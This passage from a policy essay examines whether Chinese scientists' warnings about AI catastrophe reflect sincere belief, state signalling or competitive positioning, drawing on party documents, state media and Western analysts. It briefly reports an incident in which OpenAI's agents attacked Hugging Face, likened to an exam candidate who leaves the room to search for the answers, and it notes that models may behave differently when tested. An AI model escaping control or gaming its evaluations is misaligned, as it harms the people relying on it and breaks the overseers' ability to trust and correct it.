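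Sheehan thinks Xi sets the direction of AI policy but does not make every important decision himself, as many foreigners assume he does. In Sheehan's view, Xi also acts as a backstop, so nobody will adopt a rule that contradicts his stated wishes. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other areas, but they had not done so for the AI regulations. The regulations were also less uncompromising than policies he managed closely, such as the zero-COVID lockdowns.

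The Cyberspace Administration of China, the party's internet regulator, often has scholars from think tanks under other ministries help draft its regulations. In April 2023 it published a draft on generative AI that would have required a chatbot's training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer knew how to guarantee. Chinese scholars and companies debated the draft openly, and the final version was much less restrictive. The debate may not have caused every change, but the regulator had clearly not dictated the experts' opinions in advance.

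If warnings about loss of control work in the same way, they are more like lobbying than official announcements. That would explain why scientists repeat them in Chinese to domestic audiences, and why they ask for more than the state has offered. In October 2023, Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that urged large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Chinese leaders have shown no sign of requiring this.

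Sheehan's examples show that Chinese experts can influence AI rules on matters such as delivery schedules. They do not show that experts changed the leadership's mind about human extinction, a much less familiar subject for a ministry. The party can also influence experts without instructing them. Scientists who want officials to listen know that few proposals survive if they conflict with party ideology. Even when the warnings they write are their own, they will probably leave out anything the party would find offensive, such as a suggestion that its own control of AI is part of the danger.

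### What the dates show

Dates can help separate the two accounts, since a theme that began with officials should usually appear first in party documents, and one that began with scientists should usually appear first in papers and talks. The table lists the main statements. Most of the dates up to 2024 come from Sheehan's two studies.

| Date | Scientists and advisers | Party and government |
|---|---|---|
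| 2018 | | Xi calls for AI that is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable" |
| June 2019 | The science ministry's expert committee includes "secure/safe and controllable" in its principles | |
| 2020–2021 | Yao raises AI safety in talks; Gao and colleagues write about catastrophe | |
| September 2021 | The expert committee calls for AI to be "always under human control" | |
| October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and others sign the first joint declaration | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI to remain always under human control |
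| July 2024 | Yao and Zhou argue for more safety research | The Third Plenum calls for oversight of AI safety |
| July 2026 | Zeng tells a forum in Beijing that AI could cause extinction | Xi calls for measures against loss of control |
| November 2026 | | *Qiushi* publishes a warning about human survival |

Influence seems to have run in both directions, sometimes through the same people. In 2019 the expert committee repeated part of a phrase that Xi had used the year before. In 2021 it used a phrase about human control that appeared in Xi's initiative two years later. Sheehan notes the similarity and thinks the initiative gave the principle the top leadership's endorsement. The committee advises a ministry, so its 2021 document was already partly official, and some of these people are hard to classify as either "scientists" or "the state".

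The early warnings are evidence against the idea that the state instructed the scientists. Gao and his colleagues wrote in 2021 about machines that improve themselves until people cannot control them, and Western analysts have not pointed to any party document published before then that described this. There is no particular evidence that officials encouraged the scientists privately, though a defender of the state-signal reading could suggest it, since party leaders do argue through internal channels before they publish a policy. Anyone who makes that argument should be able to say what would count against it.

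The later dates are less useful for working out who influenced whom. The declaration and Xi's initiative both came out in October 2023, too close together for either to have caused the other. Scientists and officials may also have reacted to the same events. ChatGPT alarmed both groups, as did the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so the group that spoke first did not necessarily persuade the other.

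Comparing dates can also exaggerate experts' influence. Analysts who look for the origins of a party document will nearly always find a scholar who said something similar earlier, because scholars make so many proposals. Analysts have less reason to record the proposals that officials ignored, such as the one about a third of research budgets. A fairer test would list everything a fixed group of experts asked for in 2021 and count how much of it appeared in official documents by 2026. A draft or memo that shows an official taking up an expert's idea would be better evidence still. The closest link so far is Xue, who chairs the committee behind the 2021 text and co-wrote the 2023 paper that warned of extinction.

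### The Third Plenum decision

Official texts show more directly what the leadership thinks, though they can be just as hard to interpret. The Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's top leaders held about every five years, produces a plan for economic and social policy. In the official English translation of the July 2024 decision, the leaders called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

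*The Economist* asked the following month whether Xi was an "AI doomer", and read the decision as a sign that he takes catastrophic risk seriously. There is a reasonable case for this reading. Few Chinese documents rank higher, and one of this rank would not contradict Xi's known wishes. The clause is in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological threats. Sheehan is confident that it is not about censorship, because the party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section.

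But a large AI disaster need not involve an AI that escapes control. A faulty system at a chemical plant or a cyberattack on a power grid would fit the same list. Official commentaries over the following weeks did not make clear which risks the leaders meant. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not refer explicitly to the risks of frontier AI. An opinion article in the *People's Daily* was much closer to Western concerns, calling for "frontier safety technology" and for general-purpose large models that people can control.

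Sheehan concluded that the party planned to act, but that it was still unclear which threats it had in mind. He also thought a new safety institution would be a useful sign. CnAISDA followed seven months later, though its value as a sign depends on what it can do. Sheehan adds that Chinese policy advisers often quote an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A leader could believe that and still approve the clause on AI safety.

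*The Economist* therefore inferred more than the text supports. The decision was collective and covered much of Chinese economic and social policy, so one clause in it is weak evidence of how alarmed Xi himself was. His remarks on loss of control in July 2026 make the magazine's view of him more plausible now, but he made them two years later, after much more capable systems had appeared, and he may have changed his mind in between.

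### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 the party journal *Qiushi* published an article with a far more explicit warning. It said that in an "intelligence explosion" (or a "burst", as some Chinese readers understand the term), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

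Sheehan's judgement depends on both the wording and the outlet. Chinese scientists had used equally strong words for years. On 4 July, Zeng had told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Higher-ranking texts, such as Xi's speech that month, had been more restrained. So the article shows that a claim scientists had long made had become acceptable in a journal meant to explain the party's thinking to its officials.

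An earlier piece on *Qiushi*'s website, dated 24 July, gives some idea of how it got there. The commentator asked who should take the blame if AI escapes control. He began with the attack on Hugging Face and compared OpenAI's agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. He then explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paper clips because making them is its only goal. He concluded from this, as many Western safety researchers would, that the result of thousands of small actions may be unsafe even if every sentence an AI produces is safe.

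The commentator cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely, and Elon Musk's warnings. He also gave the opposing view of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, before concluding that more and more people regard loss of control as a "real" risk rather than science fiction. He cited no Chinese scientist on the danger. This counts against the view that Yao and Zeng persuaded the party, because here the idea seems to have come from famous foreigners and an American accident. The choice of names may have been tactical, since he also blamed the accident on America's market-led approach to AI, and citing foreigners suited that argument. Still, Chinese officials and party writers can read Hinton directly, without relying on Chinese scientists to relay his views.

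The July commentary ranks below the November article because it appeared on the website and not in the journal. Its byline, Zhong Yan (钟言), could be an ordinary name, but it also sounds like "China's words", and party outlets often use such puns as collective pen names. If Zhong Yan is a collective pen name, the piece would probably count as quasi-authoritative.

The significance of the November article also depends on its author's rank. *Qiushi* is an authoritative outlet, but it publishes speeches by Xi, articles by ministers, and essays by scholars and its own staff, which do not carry equal weight. A warning about human survival would be close to a statement of policy if a Politburo member signed it, but coming from a professor it would mainly show that the editors found it acceptable. Publication in *Qiushi* is enough to show that such language is not taboo in the party, but not that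 the leadership shares the fear.

This is why some people may read the article as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy, a possibility that jacquesthibs raises. Permission to publish is closer to endorsement here than it is for Zeng, because the editors are party officials and know that readers will treat their choices as guidance, but the two are still not the same. The best test is whether Xi, the Central Committee or several ministries begin to describe AI as a possible threat to human survival. If they do, the article will look like the first sign of a new party line, but if nobody repeats the language, it was probably just the journal's view.

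Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen three days after the article appeared, and Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. Party editors may have timed the article to prepare officials for such an agreement, or to show the Americans that China took the subject seriously. The timing may equally be a coincidence, as the editors could have been working on the article for months. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

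Neither *Qiushi* text calls for a slowdown. In July the commentator wrote that the danger was certainly no reason to refuse to develop or use AI, and called for governing it faster while developing it. On this point the party's writers are closer to Gao than to Zeng. Someone who treated Zeng as the voice of the state would have roughly anticipated the danger the party later acknowledged, but not the remedy it proposed.

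### What else worries China's leaders?

Other officials have written about AI with different priorities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that put political stability first. Chan mentions a warning from the head of China's main security agency, presumably Chen, that adversaries could now use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The official pointed to some of the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That warning is about foreigners who control a powerful AI, not an AI that nobody controls.

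A serving minister's essay is better evidence of official priorities than anything a scientist says, because the minister has staff, money and legal powers. But Chen's ministry exists to protect the party from spies and subversion, so he would probably see almost any new technology as that kind of threat. Sheehan describes Chinese ministries as rivals for influence, and the science ministry, the internet regulator and the security services may each present AI as the kind of problem they are equipped to handle. Chen's essay shows that political stability remains a leading concern in at least one powerful ministry, but not that his colleagues dismiss loss of control.

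Chan argues more broadly that Western AI safety experts too often assume China shares their fears. He thinks existential risk is not central to Chinese AI policy, and that policymakers expect any runaway progress to be far off. For now they worry more about deepfakes of political leaders and chatbots that give politically unacceptable answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. They also worry about people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, and about social unrest that could bring down the party. They want resilient supplies of chips and faster use of AI across the economy.

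His evidence about rules is strong. Most new AI models for the public must pass a set of tests before release, and the regulations are generally aimed at political and social risks. Sheehan similarly concluded in 2023 that controlling information was the overriding goal of China's AI regulations. The pre-release tests take up officials' time and delay Chinese products, so they are a fairly good guide to what the party-state has cared about most.

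Officials wrote most of these rules before the incidents of 2026, however, so the rules mainly reflect earlier official thinking. Chan himself describes limited signs of change. Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely, and a senior official at the internet regulator has since warned of "extreme loss of control", citing American incidents. In an essay published two months before the *Qiushi* article, Chan wrote that China's political leaders do not call superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. The article would refute him only if its author turns out to be one of those leaders.

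Chan and *The Economist* are also answering slightly different questions. Xi could take catastrophic risk seriously, as the magazine inferred, while ranking it below political control and economic growth, as Chan's account implies. The *Qiushi* article is evidence that party leaders have thought about the danger, but much weaker evidence of how they would rank it. The tests that developers must pass before release would be better evidence of that ranking. Chan's argument would be much weaker if regulators began requiring Chinese companies to test whether a model resists being shut down, and blocked the release of models that failed.

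## Do the statements serve China's competitive position?

On the positioning reading, Chinese scientists' warnings are meant to help China compete with the United States, or at least Beijing lets foreigners hear them for that reason. People who suspect this rarely say what advantage China would gain. There are at least four possibilities, and each would lead observers to expect different behavior from Beijing.

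| Version | Supposed advantage | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Warnings persuade American laboratories to slow down | Beijing welcomes American calls for restraint, or keeps quiet about them | Beijing attacks a serious American proposal to slow down |
| Chips | Warnings make American limits on chip sales look like an obstacle to safety | Chinese speakers tie safety cooperation to trade | Beijing cooperates on safety while the limits stay in place |
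| Influence | Warnings win China a say in global rules, especially among developing countries | Beijing objects mainly to being left out, and sets up organisations of its own | Beijing turns down an equal place in making the rules |
| Nothing to lose | A country that is behind can call for caution without giving anything up | Warnings come without limits on Chinese developers, and fade as China catches up | Beijing imposes costly limits at home, or keeps warning after it has caught up |

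### Who makes these arguments?

Politicians in Washington usually imply the slowdown version without quite stating it, though Representative Harrigan's complaint about the Sanders panel came close to doing so. In September 2026 David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, warned against slowing down and so handing "the whole ball game to China", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. Both men claimed that China would gain from a slowdown, but that does not show that Chinese scientists warn about AI in order to cause one.

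How much China would gain depends on what slows down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race too little to matter, and that it is unclear even which country they would help. A slowdown of all frontier development would matter more. Suppose that Chinese developers are six months behind and keep their present pace, while the Americans halve theirs. The gap then shrinks by half a month every month, so the Chinese catch up in

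6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months.

The figures are illustrative, and they assume that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, though it probably does to some extent. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, and they would have less to learn from American laboratories that had slowed down.

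It is hard to find a Western analyst who openly defends the chip version, but the state-backed *Global Times* has used AI safety to argue against American restrictions. CNA reports that a September editorial in the paper warned that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". The best evidence on how Beijing connects the two subjects comes from Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* he recalls that Biden's officials pushed to discuss AI safety with Xi and at first got "the cold shoulder", partly because Beijing was unhappy about export controls. If Beijing had seen safety talks as a way to get the controls lifted, it should have been keener. It may have been holding out for a better offer, but it eventually agreed to talk while the controls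 remained. The scientists' joint declarations also fit this version poorly, since their main requests are for things like audits and red lines, not freer trade in chips.

The influence version has the strongest support among China specialists. Sheehan told China Media Project in 2024 that Chinese leaders used to treat AI governance mainly as a way to manage public opinion, but now saw it as a matter of national power and geopolitical positioning. He also said that top leaders were paying attention to AI safety, so he evidently saw the two as compatible. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as a bid for inclusion after other countries had formed their network of safety institutes without China.

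Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in the institute's *AI Under Heaven—01* that the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai is a "shopfront" for Chinese products and governance ideas. Xi endorsed "open source and openness" at the July 2026 conference, and two days after it opened, Alibaba announced that its next model would be open-source, unlike the previous one. A government that wants friends in poorer countries will probably win more of them with cheap models than with warnings about extinction. The desire for influence therefore explains China's interest in AI governance better than it explains why a particular scientist talks about machines that deceive people.

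Gewirtz also comes closest to arguing that China has nothing to lose. He thinks Beijing changed its mind about safety talks partly because it saw "little downside". But he was describing the government's attitude to an agenda item, and people often believe in what they agree to, even when agreeing risks little. Chorzempa adds a reason why Chinese companies might spend little on safety themselves. He thinks they expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and believe they can "piggyback" on the results.

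The evidence is mixed on whether China's safety measures burden its own companies. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America and Johns Hopkins, writes in an article for the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026) that some Chinese companies were so anxious to comply with new rules on companion chatbots that they withdrew their AI agents from app stores. Those rules were clearly a burden, but they deal with self-harm, not loss of control. Regulators have begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents, which would be a better test if it keeps products off the market. The evidence so far goes against the prediction that warnings fade as China catches up. Chan describes the best Chinese models as nearly as powerful as the American ones, and official language about loss of control became stronger in 2026.

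### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must slow down how fast they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The heads of three leading American developers had now accepted the argument for slowing down, which was about as much as anyone in Beijing could have wanted if they had hoped that talk of danger would slow American AI.

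Chinese officials and state newspapers attacked the proposal within two days. On Sunday *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On Monday a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering", and *China Daily* described the executives' agreement as a "coordinated play". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper as saying the play was meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI.

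This is the opposite of what the slowdown version predicts. Beijing would have lost nothing by staying silent, but it spoke and helped the Americans who opposed the idea. That same week, David Sacks told Fox News that China had "already rejected" a slower pace.

The evidence would be stronger if Amodei had proposed only a slowdown. He also said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that he wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. *Global Times* objected in particular to the order of these steps, accusing Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.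 UU* (2026). In the example above, if the curbs also halved China's pace, the gap would stay at six months indefinitely. Beijing could therefore have rejected Amodei's plan even if it liked the idea of an American slowdown.

China had a chance to ask for better terms when Xi visited Washington later that month. Neither government agreed to slow anything down, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Xi publicly called for preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. Xi may have asked for more in private, but Chan points out that Chinese companies are trying to speed up, which is a good reason to doubt it.

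A defender of the slowdown version could say that Beijing attacked the proposal to protect it, knowing that Chinese approval would ruin its chances in Washington. This is possible, but if both praise and condemnation count as signs of the same plot, no Chinese statement could be evidence against the slowdown version.

The evidence fits the influence version much better. *China Daily* compared the three executives to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI, and Guo called for all parties to work together. Even *China Daily*'s hostile editorial ended by recommending the planned safety talks between the two governments and cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone". *China is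 ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting the standards.

But a government that sincerely feared AI would also object to rules its main rival had drafted without it. The September reaction is good evidence that Beijing wants influence over the rules, but it doesn't show whether the motive is safety, prestige or commercial advantage.

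### Why state newspapers are a poor guide to scientists

The reaction came from a ministry and party-controlled newspapers. None of the editorials reports what Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi thought of Amodei's essay. Editors also choose which experts to quote. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes one who called Amodei's remarks about China "hostile" and "groundless". That expert was judging Amodei's politics more than whether AI could escape control.

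Some of the same newspapers accepted the danger while rejecting the proposal. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a *Global Times* report from 14 September, Chen (2026) argues that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks. An official standards body released the new safety framework on the same day that *China Daily* published its editorial. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* points out that the framework's warning about recursive self-improvement concerned the same danger that Amodei had used to argue for slowing down. A reader would need to see both the editorials and the framework to understand that China recognised the problem but did not agree with Amodei's proposal.

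Scientists who did agree with him had good reasons not to say so. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet in China's public debate about AI to control rather than consent. She wrote in June, but her point applies at least as well to a week in which the foreign ministry had taken a public position. If no Chinese scientist endorsed a slowdown that week, foreigners could learn very little from the silence.

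### Taking the risk seriously but refusing to slow down

Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks foreigners misread the September reaction as dismissive because they did not know how much AI regulation Beijing was already planning. On the Trivium China Podcast, she argued that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

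Her account explains why Chinese regulators can write rules about AI agents in the same month that the foreign ministry condemns a call for restraint. Beijing controls the pace of development when it writes the rules itself, but would not under a slowdown that an American executive designed, with chip controls attached. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which she sees as a geopolitical position as well as a commercial one. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese originals, and China would lose much of that influence if the world decided that open-weight models were too dangerous to release.

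Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open-weight releases. Based on its behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, she also expects it to close off access rather than tell other countries what had happened. Such secrecy would be hard to reconcile with the slogan that AI safety is a global public good. It would not prove that the slogan was a trick, since a frightened government may hide an accident precisely because it is serious.

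Lee starts from a similar puzzle. Trump had sided with Beijing against restraint, yet the two governments agreed to manage AI risks together. She argues that the two countries are having different debates. Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast capabilities should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure them. The main Chinese argument, she thinks, is about control and speed, because officials want companies to adopt AI quickly but worry that its spread could weaken the party's hold on information and social order. Lee does not present China's position as a ploy, and she has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing, since she works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that wants America to stay ahead in technology.

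Lee links the two sides of the Chinese debate to particular institutions. The internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security, whose minister Chen Yixin put political security first in his September essay, favour control. The economic planning commission and the industry ministry favour speed and are carrying out a plan for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A smaller group, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the academics who sign international statements, worries about frontier risks. She thinks this group has far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

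If she is right, Beijing's rejection of a slowdown mainly reflects the views of the powerful ministries and is hardly evidence of what the scientists think. An elaborate scheme to slow America would also be less likely, because the officials with the most power are busy with deepfakes and adoption targets. Companies have similar priorities. A Chinese developer usually has more to fear from a chatbot that says something politically forbidden than from a distant catastrophe. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, whereas a company helping to impress foreigners with China's concern for safety would be expected to publish them.

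Lee's division is probably too neat, as she partly admits. The internet regulator is on her "control" side, but it also supervises the standards body that wrote the warning about self-improving AI. Concern about losing control of AI has therefore reached beyond a few academics to at least one powerful institution. Lee also infers each institution's authority mostly from its responsibilities, but an adviser with no formal power can still persuade a minister.

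### Chinese suspicion of American warnings

Many Chinese commentators distrust American warnings about AI. Chinese media have called these warnings "fear marketing" by companies that want to protect their lead, according to NDTV's summary of Lily Kuo's reporting. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) compares the executives' words with their actions, much as a Western analyst might do with Chinese officials. It notes that the companies asking for a slowdown were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to go public, and concludes that they wanted to keep their dominance of the market.

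The comparison is fair, but the conclusion does not follow. A company may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, which is why Amodei asked for coordination. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another *Global Times* article, goes further, quoting experts who think that Americans who want to slow down and those who want to press ahead share the aim of containing China. These experts could explain any American policy this way, just as the American who sees a Chinese plot in both praise and condemnation could explain either.

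Some of the suspicion is well founded, because American companies say openly that they want to stay ahead of China. *2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May, calls it essential for America and its allies to keep their lead over the Chinese Communist Party. The paper had been public for four months by then, so Chinese readers did not have to guess that this was one of Anthropic's motives.

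Until then, many of them had seen a milder portrayal of Amodei. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology", which describes the party as a threat and warns of AI-enabled totalitarian rule. AI Era, an influential Chinese WeChat account, summarised the essay enthusiastically and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". AI Frontiers examined 61 Chinese sources on this and three other Western essays, and found that 85 per cent took no position for or against. Only 18 per cent of those that discussed Amodei's essay mentioned the rivalry between America and China. One financial news site translated nearly all of his essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the party.

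The omissions probably came from cautious editors rather than state instructions. Either way, many Chinese readers saw Amodei's fears about AI without his views on China. In September, *Global Times* and *China Daily* led with those views and portrayed him as having written a Cold War playbook. Something similar happens in English when one editor collects a Chinese scientist's warnings and another describes his links to the party.

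Chinese technologists joined in. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post went viral, and most of the comments supported him. Liu expected AI to match his own skill at writing specialised code within a year, and said he kept working on it because other companies would build it anyway. He feared that a few companies would own the technology, but said little about AI escaping human control.

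ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, which translates parts of his post, also describes a conversation in Seoul that summer with a Chinese conference-goer who had worked around AI for years and read the research. The author explained that Amodei supports export controls because he prefers democracy to dictatorship and expects AI to bring enormous power. The man was baffled and asked whether that was really the only reason. According to ChinaTalk, political analysts in Beijing use balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American executives do, so they tend to overlook sincere conviction. Americans who look only at a Chinese scientist's employer can make the same mistake.

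### One vocabulary for two purposes

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, criticizes American warnings more carefully. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) accepts that frontier models pose "genuine risks" in cyber, biological and chemical security. She objects that people use the same words to describe these risks and to justify shutting out a competitor, so outsiders can no longer tell which a speaker is doing.

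Dong's example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company released to selected institutions in April 2026, before the wider public. This required classifying the model as potentially catastrophic, mostly by standards that American institutions had written for American products. Some organisations got full access, while others got limited access or none. She thinks access depended more on political alliances than on safety records. She argues that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" have thus become tools of industrial policy and have given export controls "a respectable name".

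She does not show that Anthropic chose its partners for political reasons. A company worried only about cyberattacks might also start with organisations in its own country, which it knows and can sue. But this supports her broader argument, because either motive would produce the same list of partners, so an outsider could not infer the motive from the list.

Dong uses mostly American examples, but the argument also applies to China, for instance to the slogan about a global public good. She concedes that a Chinese promise of safety would not reassure Washington without outside checks, "however sincere it may be".

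She therefore proposes to make sincerity less important. During the Cold War, the superpowers limited their weapons before they trusted each other, using satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections to check compliance. For AI, she suggests repeatable tests by third parties before a system is released, and afterwards records of what it did that nobody can secretly alter. Cryptography could prove some facts about a model to outsiders without revealing its weights, the numbers produced by training, which rivals would like to steal.

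David Sacks disagrees. He told Fox News that America could verify Soviet commitments on nuclear weapons but could not verify any Chinese commitment on AI. Dong admits that the methods are immature, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Engineers could help settle this disagreement, unlike the arguments about motives.

### Useful and sincere

Amodei is a good example of how a warning can be both sincere and strategically useful. Limits on chip sales to China would probably help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. According to ChinaTalk, he nevertheless sincerely believes that AI is dangerous and that democracies need to win. If sincerity is plausible in an American executive with billions of dollars at stake, it is at least as plausible in a Chinese professor whose warnings happen to suit his government. Sheehan took a similar view of Beijing, writing in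 2024 that its concern about AI safety had risen but remained entangled with geopolitical competition.

A statement's usefulness to Beijing is also a misleading sign of whether the speaker is sincere, because it affects which statements foreigners hear. Suppose 100 Chinese scientists all mean what they say. Fifty say things that suit Beijing, such as that countries should cooperate on AI safety, and fifty say awkward things, such as that Chinese laboratories are careless. Officials and editors help 40 of the first group to reach a foreign audience, but only 4 of the second. Foreigners then hear from 44 scientists, of whom 40, or 91 per cent, say something that serves China's interests, and could wrongly conclude that the scientists are working for the state. These figures are invented, but anyone who judges Chinese scientists by the statements that reach Washington or London faces this problem.

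Suspicion of China can also serve American commercial interests. Samm Sacks often hears Western commentators say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the party. She says people use this claim as a pretext for blocking new safeguards in the United States, and she thinks it ignores the range of opinion inside China. Some of the people who repeat the claim surely believe it, even though it helps American companies avoid regulation.

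## How did DeepSeek and the official initiatives of 2025 change the interpretations?

Until January 2025, Western readers could treat Chinese warnings mostly as comments on a technology that Americans were building. Sheehan wrote in August 2024 that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI safety. Some observers doubted that China was seriously trying to build human-level AI and thought its companies and officials only wanted useful products. That belief fitted the early years of Chinese AI policy. Singer and Sheehan explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that between 2017 and 2020 Chinese leaders understood AI mainly through applications such as surveillance and speech recognition.

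DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou with ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as the most advanced American models. The American chipmaker Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that attentive analysts had been following DeepSeek, but that participants in the wider American debate had not expected its success.

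R1 alone did not show that China was pursuing human-level AI, because a company that only wanted good products might have built the same model. The companies' stated aims are better evidence. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of every department to help lead the development of artificial general intelligence, and Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a stock market listing on the same goal. The government's main programme, AI+, aims to spread AI through the rest of the economy. The old belief that China was not pursuing human-level AI therefore looks wrong about some Chinese companies, though it may still be right about much of the government.

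### Two opposite lessons

One lesson from R1 is that Chinese safety statements are now more credible, because China would give up more by acting on them. Suppose a joint declaration calls for a halt to any model that scores above 100 on a capability test. If the best American model scores 110 and the best Chinese model scores 80, a Chinese scientist who signs is asking nothing of developers at home. If the Chinese model scores 108, the same signature asks those developers to stop too.

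After DeepSeek's rise in 2025, a Chinese scientist who signed an AI safety statement might annoy officials who were celebrating a national success, a risk he would not have faced in 2023. His signature is therefore somewhat better evidence of sincerity, but not much better, since he still risks little by signing.

Chinese leaders also gained a more selfish reason to listen. Singer and colleagues point out that an accident could now begin in a Chinese laboratory, which may worry leaders more than foreign products that most citizens cannot access. In March 2025 China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, warned that AI might open Pandora's box. In April the Politburo held only its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

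But the leadership's treatment of DeepSeek also supports the opposite conclusion, that development comes first. Premier Li Qiang invited the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's draft work report, and Liang soon met Xi Jinping as well. The government announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund. State companies and local governments hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models despite heavy debts. These events are good evidence of what the leadership wanted most in early 2025, but hardly evidence of what Andrew Yao or Zeng Yi believed. Both had been warning about AI since well before R1.

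Singer and Sheehan argue that the party tightens its control of technology companies when it considers Chinese technology strong and the economy is growing, and loosens control when both are weak. It cracked down between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition and the economy was recovering well from the first lockdowns. It relaxed after ChatGPT appeared, as growth fell to 3.1 per cent. After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese AI looked strong while the economy remained weak, so the two conditions diverged for the first time since 2017.

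One crackdown and one relaxation are weak evidence for a forecast, and the crackdown was mostly about information and the power of large companies. But there were early signs of tighter control in 2025. Provincial officials reportedly began screening DeepSeek's potential investors, some of its employees gave up their passports, and the authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Singer and Sheehan think that companies that used to set their own frontier safety policies may now hesitate to depart from what the party seems to want. If so, a safety statement by DeepSeek is weaker evidence of its managers' beliefs than it would have been in 2023, and foreigners have fewer chances to question them.

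### What did the seventeen companies promise?

The first initiative came in December 2024, a month before R1, when seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, led the effort under the ministry's guidance. The companies promised to look for severe dangers by attacking their own models (red-teaming), to be open about their models' capabilities and limits, and to give people inside the company responsibility for safety.

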